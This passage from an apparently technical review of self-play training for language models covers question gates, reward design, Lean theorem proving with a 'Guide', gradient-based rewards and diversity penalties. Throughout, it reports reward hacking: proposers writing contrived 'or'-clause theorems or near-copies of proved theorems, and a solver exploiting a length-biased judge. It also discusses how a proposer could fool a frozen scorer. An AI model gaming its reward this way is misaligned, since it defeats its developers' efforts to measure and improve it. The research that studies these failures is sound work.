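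Even so, 10% is far from the near-total collapse that Pu and colleagues saw. A live proposer can explain the difference because the share of faulty questions changes as it trains. The small model used earlier gives a rough idea of how. Suppose again that the solver gets 80% of sound questions right and matches the reference answer of a faulty one 5% of the time. If 10% of questions are faulty at first, and each round's mix of sound and faulty questions is in proportion to the reward each kind earned in the previous round, the faulty share rises to 35%, then 71%, then 92%. With a gate that passes 90% of sound questions and 5% of faulty ones, the faulty share falls to 3% after one round and below 1% after two. Real training moves much more slowly because one update changes a model only a little, but the direction should be the same.

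Pu and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which faulty questions enter the pool, change what the proposer writes next, and so bring in more faulty questions. They also point out that the model collapsed with a leak of 40%, even though their gate then had a J of 0.6, far above Rad and colleagues' threshold of zero.

That comparison is a bit loose because Rad and colleagues' J measures how well a marker sorts answers, while the gate sorts questions. The leak runs also used a self-consistency reward. If ten of 16 attempts share a wrong answer and four are right, each wrong attempt gets a reward of 0.63 and each right one gets 0.25, so the marking was already misleading on some questions. A leaky run with a frozen proposer would show how much of the damage comes from the proposer's learning, but Pu and colleagues don't report one.

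### The penalty that stopped Search Self-play

Search Self-play normally gives its proposer a reward of 0 for a question that fails the filters. Lu and colleagues tried a reward of −0.1 instead. The share of valid questions fell towards zero, and the proposer's average reward fell towards −0.1. The solver's reward rose, but the solver was practising the same few questions repeatedly, because the program filled its batches from a store of old questions that it never cleared.

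Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change REINFORCE's average update, so rewards of −0.1 for a failure and 0.6 for a success should have the same average effect as rewards of 0 and 0.7. The penalty therefore looks harmless or even helpful in theory, but this equivalence holds only on average over many attempts, and Search Self-play takes one attempt per answer.

After a failed attempt, a reward of zero leaves the model unchanged, while a reward of −0.1 makes everything it wrote in that attempt less likely, including sensible searches, without making anything in particular more likely. Early in training almost every question fails, so almost every update comes from this penalty. Lu and colleagues describe the result as a "death spiral", in which the penalty makes the proposer's output more random, and more random output is even less likely to pass.

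The store of old questions probably wasn't the cause. In the earlier comparison of ways to fill a batch, a run that never cleared its store but gave zero reward for failures still improved considerably.

SearchMaster also uses a negative reward, and a larger one, without this trouble. The important difference may be that Tan and colleagues compare eight attempts from the same starting document. Suppose one attempt produces a good task and the other seven fail the filters in different ways:

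| Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One good task | 0.6 | +1.84 |
| Three invalid tasks | 0.1 | +0.34 |
| Two incomplete tasks | 0 | +0.04 |
| Two with too little searching | −0.5 | −1.46 |

So training can always move the proposer towards something better. The program also discards a starting document if none of its eight tasks earns more than 0.2, so a group of only failures never affects the model. But with this grading, training makes the invalid tasks in this example slightly more likely, because they scored above the group's average.

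Other differences could also matter, since SearchMaster starts from a newer model and trains for only 20 rounds. Absolute Zero gives a reward of −1 for a proposal that breaks its rules and SPICE gives −0.1, and both trained successfully, so a negative reward doesn't by itself make training fail. The obvious experiment would be to run Search Self-play with both the −0.1 penalty and GRPO for the proposer. Lu and colleagues tried GRPO for the proposer but don't report trying it with the penalty.

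The penalty experiment suggests that strict filtering is not enough. The evidence check was on throughout and may have worked perfectly, but a filter can't help the solver if no questions pass it.

### Warning signs

The solver's training reward is a poor guide to whether training is working. In the penalty experiment, it rose as valid questions became scarce. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the true score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average reward was 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with right ones, because the wrong answers had come from the untrained model and were easy for it to produce again.

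*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and then declined. Four other common measures also gave no warning: the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's output, and two measures of how varied its wording was.

Their own measure did better. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then see how much harder the next round's text is to predict. This difference reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak and six before the main decline. They stop training when it stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. However, the measure doesn't check whether the text is correct, so a proposer that kept producing new nonsense could still score well.

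For search agents, the number of searches may give early warning that training is going wrong. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the number of steps an agent took per question jumped about 15 training steps before its reward fell. The suggested alarm threshold is one and a half times the usual number. That agent wasn't trained through self-play, however. In Search Self-play, the number of searches also rises when training goes well, so a sudden jump would be a stronger warning sign than a steady increase.

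The most direct sign is the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the questions it trains on. This gap appeared at a leak of 5%, well before accuracy on held-out questions fell. It is very easy to measure with Python, but with search questions a person or a stronger model would have to check a sample for correctness. The share of new questions passing the gate is much easier to record, and in the penalty experiment recording it would have revealed the problem while the solver's reward was still rising.

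### Does filtering matter more in other systems?

Several self-play systems have survived without a gate, including Dr. Zero; Search Self-play without its evidence check; and Propose, Solve, Verify without its screening of specifications. So Pu and colleagues' stronger claim, that no reward is enough without a gate, doesn't seem true in general.

The best support from another setting comes from mathematics. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to check samples of R-Zero's questions and found that 76.5% were valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,273 of these questions, 507 of them invalid, and trained another copy on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54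 for the other. Both had the same reward rule, so the better questions probably account for the difference.

But R-Zero already filtered for questions whose answers showed middling agreement, and in the fifth round this lowered the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 27.64%. Invalid questions tend to get mixed answers, which the filter selects for. The filter doesn't select for validity, though it seems to have some use, since it raised scores in Huang and colleagues' own experiments.

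Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, trains the solver to reply "INVALID" to a bad question. If more than half of nine replies are "INVALID", R-Quest leaves the question out of training and gives the proposer a negative reward. After ten rounds, R-Quest averaged 51.92, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.60, below the untrained model's 46.17. Without the validity judgments, R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds.

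When R-Quest's final solver gave one reply to each of a set of test questions, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones but also about 40% of the valid ones. Even a filter this rough can keep training stable, which is encouraging for search, where no exact check exists. But R-Quest uses the same judgments in both the filter and the proposer's reward, so its results don't show which of the two matters more.

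It is also unclear whether larger models would resist bad questions better, since the models in these comparisons of gates and rewards have 3 or 4 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang give some reason to doubt that they would. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters to write database queries, using 600 human-written examples, 62% of which contained errors. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower than after training on corrected versions of the same examples. Faulty data therefore harms large models too, although this experiment had no proposer to make the data worse.

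The biggest difference between Pu and colleagues' Python experiment and search is probably the kind of leak. In the experiment, every failed program had the same chance of getting in, so the proposer couldn't learn which faults would pass. The evidence check in Search Self-play makes much more predictable mistakes. It will probably pass a question like "Temptations singer" almost every time, and a proposer rewarded for the solver's failures can learn to write more of them. A 5% leak could therefore do more damage in search than it did in Python. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the seven combinations on search questions.

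## Can a question be valid and still be useless for training?

A question can pass every validity check and still be useless for training the solver. Bailey and colleagues found this in theorem proving. Their proposer writes statements in Lean, and the Lean compiler checks every proof, much as Verus checks programs. Faulty questions do little harm in this setting because a false statement has no proof, so the solver learns nothing from it and the proposer gets no reward. The proposer still learned to get high rewards with statements that were provable and hard but of little use.

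### True theorems that nobody would want

Bailey and colleagues tested how many theorems self-play could eventually prove from a fixed set of 3,323 hard targets, ranging from school mathematics to undergraduate level. The proposer and solver both started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every target. For each target the solver had never proved, the proposer wrote one simpler statement meant to help with the proof, and the solver attempted that too.

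When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, its statements became long and contrived. Over 80% of their conclusions eventually contained an "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more provable statements to practise on than under the full method, but it proved fewer of the targets.

The logic of "or" suggests why this form pays so well. Here is an invented example:

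*For every positive whole number n, either n² is even, or n + 7 is prime, or n³ − n is divisible by 6.*

The third clause is always true, and the other two are decoys that make the statement harder to prove without adding any mathematics worth learning. A proof only has to establish one clause, so the solver's main difficulty is choosing the right one. Suppose the solver proves the third clause in 80% of attempts when that clause stands alone, but picks one of the three at random when they appear together. Its solve rate falls to 27%, and a reward of 1 minus the solve rate rises from 0.20 to 0.73.

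### The Guide

The remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play or SGS, adds a third role called the *Guide*. This is a frozen copy of the starting model that reads the target and the proposer's statement and gives three marks. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means that proving the statement would make the target much easier. Complexity runs from 0 for a single clear conclusion to 4 for a tangle of unrelated clauses. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has premises it doesn't need and 0 otherwise. Then

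Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The score can't fall below 0, and it is automatically 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. The highest possible score is 8. The proposer earns

reward = (1 − solve rate) × Guide score

The first factor becomes 0 if every attempt fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in its round. (The training program also rescales the rewards in each round to run from 0 to 1.)

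Suppose the solver proves a contrived statement in one of eight attempts and a clean, related one in two of eight. A reward based only on solve rate would be 0.875 for the contrived statement and 0.75 for the clean one. If the Guide scores them 0 and 6, their rewards before rescaling are 0 and 4.5. Because the reward multiplies difficulty by the Guide score, a statement with a Guide score of 0 earns no reward, however hard it is.

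*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) similarly multiplies three scores to reward a proposer of optimisation problems. The scores measure whether the problem is valid, whether the proposer's own code solves it correctly, and whether its structure is informative. This reward worked better than a baseline that used the solve rate.

In SGS, the difference was visible in the proposed statements. Given a target about the sides of a triangle, the proposer with the Guide, late in training, wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which a proof by cases would need. Without the Guide, it wrote a convoluted string of "or" clauses for the same target.

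### What each part contributes

To compare versions of the method, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts the model has generated, R₀ is the starting share, M sets the midpoint of the curve and B its steepness. The curve levels off at A, which estimates how many targets the method would solve if training went on indefinitely.

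| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Better than training the solver alone, worse than either version above |
| Proposer not shown the targets, no Guide | No better than training the solver alone |

The first two ceilings differ by only 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, its ceiling varied by 1.1 points. If the other ceiling is equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. SGS had also solved more targets than the version without the Guide at every point in training, which is better evidence for the Guide. But Bailey and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of that lead could be luck.

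Showing the proposer the targets seems to matter more than using the Guide. When the proposer couldn't see the targets, it wrote many statements that were difficult for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than it did without a proposer. With the targets but no Guide, the method still clearly beat training the solver alone, so even the contrived statements must have helped somewhat.

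*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that trains an 8-billion-parameter model for one difficult programming problem, the target, on simpler problems that its proposer derives from the target. One target is to find the largest common divisor of a group of K numbers that includes a given number. A simpler problem is to find the largest whole number that divides at least K numbers in a list. This training raised the average success rate by 35 percentage points without any way to check answers to the targets, but it didn't help when the original model almost never solved the target.

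Freezing the proposer also keeps it from drifting into contrived statements, but the solver soon becomes too strong to learn much from what a frozen proposer can write. In Bailey and colleagues' run, the number of useful new statements fell until the solver was training on little besides the targets.

### Passing a model almost a hundred times larger

After 6.3 million generated attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because the smaller model had trained on the targets throughout and had generated about 1,900 attempts per target, counting those at the proposer's statements. The result shows that long self-play can make up for a large difference in model size on a chosen set of problems, but not that the smaller model would do better on theorems it had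 never seen.

SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the solver never proved when it trained alone. This comparison slightly favors SGS, because the solver trained alone scores zero by definition and had generated 4 million attempts, compared with 8 million for SGS. Still, SGS made steady progress on these problems from the start.

### A solver that always does the same thing

A change in the solver can also stop the proposer from learning. Bailey and colleagues first trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver's attempts quickly became almost identical, which researchers call *entropy collapse* because entropy measures how varied a model's output is.

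Suppose the solver has a 30% chance of proving a statement and its eight attempts are independent. About 94% of the time, at least one attempt will succeed and at least one will fail, so the proposer usually gets some reward. But if the solver writes the same proof eight times, the solve rate is 0 or 1, and the reward is zero either way. The proposer then can't learn which statements suit the solver, even if it writes excellent ones.

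With CISPO, SGS reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without a proposer. Bailey and colleagues therefore chose a form of REINFORCE that trains the solver only on successful proofs of statements it solves in at most half of its attempts. This avoids reinforcing proofs the solver already writes reliably, and its attempts stayed varied. They think CISPO could also work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

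### Rewarding a question for where it moves the solver

The Guide judges from a question's wording whether it will help. *CompassPlay*, from September 2026, estimates this from the solver's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For any question with a correct solution, one can calculate the direction in which a small training step would move those parameters. This direction comes from the *gradient*. CompassPlay calculates the gradient for the proposer's question and for some reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. The proposer earns the cosine of the angle between them:

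reward = (g · r) ÷ (|g| × |r|)

Here g is the gradient for the question and r is the gradient for the reference problems. The reward is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by their lengths stops the proposer from earning more by writing questions with large gradients. In a test without this division, scores peaked midway through training and then fell.

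The first experiment used Absolute Zero's programming tasks but took its reference gradient from 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Three configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model gave these averages:

| What training rewards | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver, and proposer for difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Solver, and proposer for gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

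Rewarding difficulty helped with coding but not with mathematics, which supports the idea that hard questions aren't necessarily useful. The gradient-based method's 1.5-point gain over the difficulty reward in coding is fairly convincing, because results varied little across three runs. Its 2.7-point gain in mathematics is less convincing, because the standard deviation was 2.9 points. Calculating gradients also takes time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the gradient-based method led by about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

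In the second experiment, which used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, the proposer found a loophole. It wrote each new statement from a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that theorem's proof, so the easiest way to match the gradient was to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the statements eligible for a reward were near-copies. In a closer check of round 39, 77.5% were exact copies apart from changes of name and spacing. The copies were valid and provable, and the solver didn't always prove them, but they taught it almost nothing new.

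Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, 1 minus the share of overlapping symbols, cut copying to below 0.5%. CompassPlay then solved as many theorems in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. However, after 150 rounds CompassPlay had solved 2,031 theorems and the difficulty reward 2,010, a difference of only 21, and each method was run only once. Progress is slow by that stage, so even a small difference in theorems solved looks like a large saving in time.

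### Questions that differ only on the surface

Copying is harder to detect when the wording changes. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found this in R-Zero, the mathematics system that marks answers by majority vote. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that share too many words, but in different rounds its proposer generated three versions of a question about how many arrangements of the letters of "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. The versions began "Find the number of ways", "How many ways can you" and "How many ways are there".

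Other questions kept the same method and changed the numbers or the story. One asked about painting 10 houses in a row so that no neighbours match, and another about a mayor assigning colours to 20 houses under the same rule. (The second may be faulty as well as repetitive, since it calls for a "unique" colour for each of the 20 houses from a palette of 10.)

R-Diverse compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model converts the program into a list of numbers for comparison. Two questions that need the same calculation then count as similar, even if one is about rabbits and the other about cars. The proposer loses reward if its question resembles others in the same round or any stored from earlier rounds. The solver also trains on some of the stored questions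 to retain earlier skills.

On a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse reached 52.6 after five rounds. GPT-4o judged that the share of questions repeating an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. It was instructed to count any two questions that use the same technique as duplicates, so the trends are more informative than the percentages themselves.

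Repetition probably isn't the only reason R-Zero declined. The R-Quest experiments showed that its later questions were also mostly invalid. R-Diverse has no separate check for validity, and the prompt for its coding model includes an instruction to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question and continue. But removing R-Diverse's comparison with earlier rounds and its practice on stored questions lowered its average from 52.6 to 49.6, so variety seems to matter in its own right.

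Open-ended requests need similar protection. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have the proposer write a request and a hint. Its reward is based on how much less likely the model finds its own unaided answer once it has read the hint. A large shift suggests that the hint contained something the model had missed, but a long, rambling hint could also cause one. G-Zero therefore subtracts two penalties:

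length penalty = 0.03 × (hint length − 200) ÷ 100, for hints over 200 characters

repetition penalty = share of the batch made up of similarly worded requests

The penalty is 0.09 for a 500-character hint and 0.25 for a request that resembles a quarter of its batch. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for another. These gains are modest, and they don't show how much the penalties contributed. The repetition penalty relies on shared wording within one batch, so it could miss the kind of repetition that R-Diverse detects.

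### Can the proposer fool the Guide?

In principle, the proposer can learn to exploit the Guide, because the Guide is a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and the proposer has hundreds of rounds in which to find what it overrates. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) warns that when a model is trained against any learned proxy for quality, the score can keep rising after it has stopped reflecting quality.

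The Guide also depended on human help. Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's statements from a long trial run and adjusted the Guide's prompt to mark down the faults they saw. The prompt specifically penalises conclusions with many "or" clauses. Such conclusions are rare in SGS, which shows that the rule works, but not that the Guide would recognise a new kind of contrived statement. Bailey and colleagues would have to notice it and add another rule.

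With this scoring formula, a proposer could also do fairly well by ignoring the targets and writing neat theorems of the right difficulty. A nontrivial statement with no relevance to the target still earns 1 point for relevance, and can earn 3 more for having a simple conclusion and no redundant premises, for a total of 4 out of 8. Such a proposer would be much like the one in the version that never saw the targets, and that version gained nothing from its proposer.

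There is no clear sign that this happened. The average Guide score started high and stayed high, which is reassuring, but successful cheating would also keep it high. SGS's sustained lead in targets solved is stronger evidence, because the Lean compiler determines that figure and the Guide has no influence over it.

In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes open-ended tasks from documents, and a frozen copy of the starting model writes marking criteria for each task and grades the solver's answers. This judge also rejects tasks that are unrelated to the document or don't identify what they are about. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 43.1 after three rounds. Without the rejection step, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the document but whose answers still got middling grades, and the score ended at 37.4.

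The solver also exploited the judge. The judge tended to favour longer answers, so SCOPE reduces the reward for very long ones. Without that penalty, the solver shortened its reasoning to leave more room for the answer, and the score fell to 32.8. Both weakened versions performed much like the full one for two rounds and fell behind only in the third.

One possible remedy is to keep updating the judge. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, a learned probe estimates whether a task will suit the solver. Tasks that get a high estimate but that the solver fails become negative examples for training the next probe. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the Guide could similarly learn from records of which statements soon led to a solved target. They expect the hardest problems to need this, because the kind of statement that helps will change as the solver improves.

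### Long runs and large models

Most self-play experiments are too short to show whether a remedy lasts. Huang and colleagues trained for two rounds, Kwan and colleagues for three, and Li and colleagues for five rounds of only 20 training steps each. The main exception is SGS, whose longest run went through the targets more than 230 times and generated over 6 billion tokens. Without the Guide, SGS began to produce many more contrived statements only after about 4 million attempts, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

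Long runs also need questions that keep up with the solver. When Kwan and colleagues froze their proposer after the first round, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when both roles kept learning. But the proposer doesn't have to be a language model. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses an ordinary program to generate puzzles, and keeps adjusting its settings to produce puzzles at the edge of the solver's ability. On a task called DICE, this method kept improving after others had levelled off, and reached 71.8 compared with 33.3. A program like this can't drift into contrived wording, but it can only produce the kinds of puzzle someone has built into it.

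There is much less evidence on large models. The systems in this section trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in Search Self-play had 32 billion. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a large model to write practice problems, but Bailey and colleagues note that this model is a fixed version of Gemini. No leading developer seems to have published results from training its largest models with a proposer that learns alongside the solver. Bailey and colleagues expect SGS to work better with larger models, because a larger proposer should write better statements. A larger proposer might also produce contrived forms that a hand-written rubric doesn't cover.
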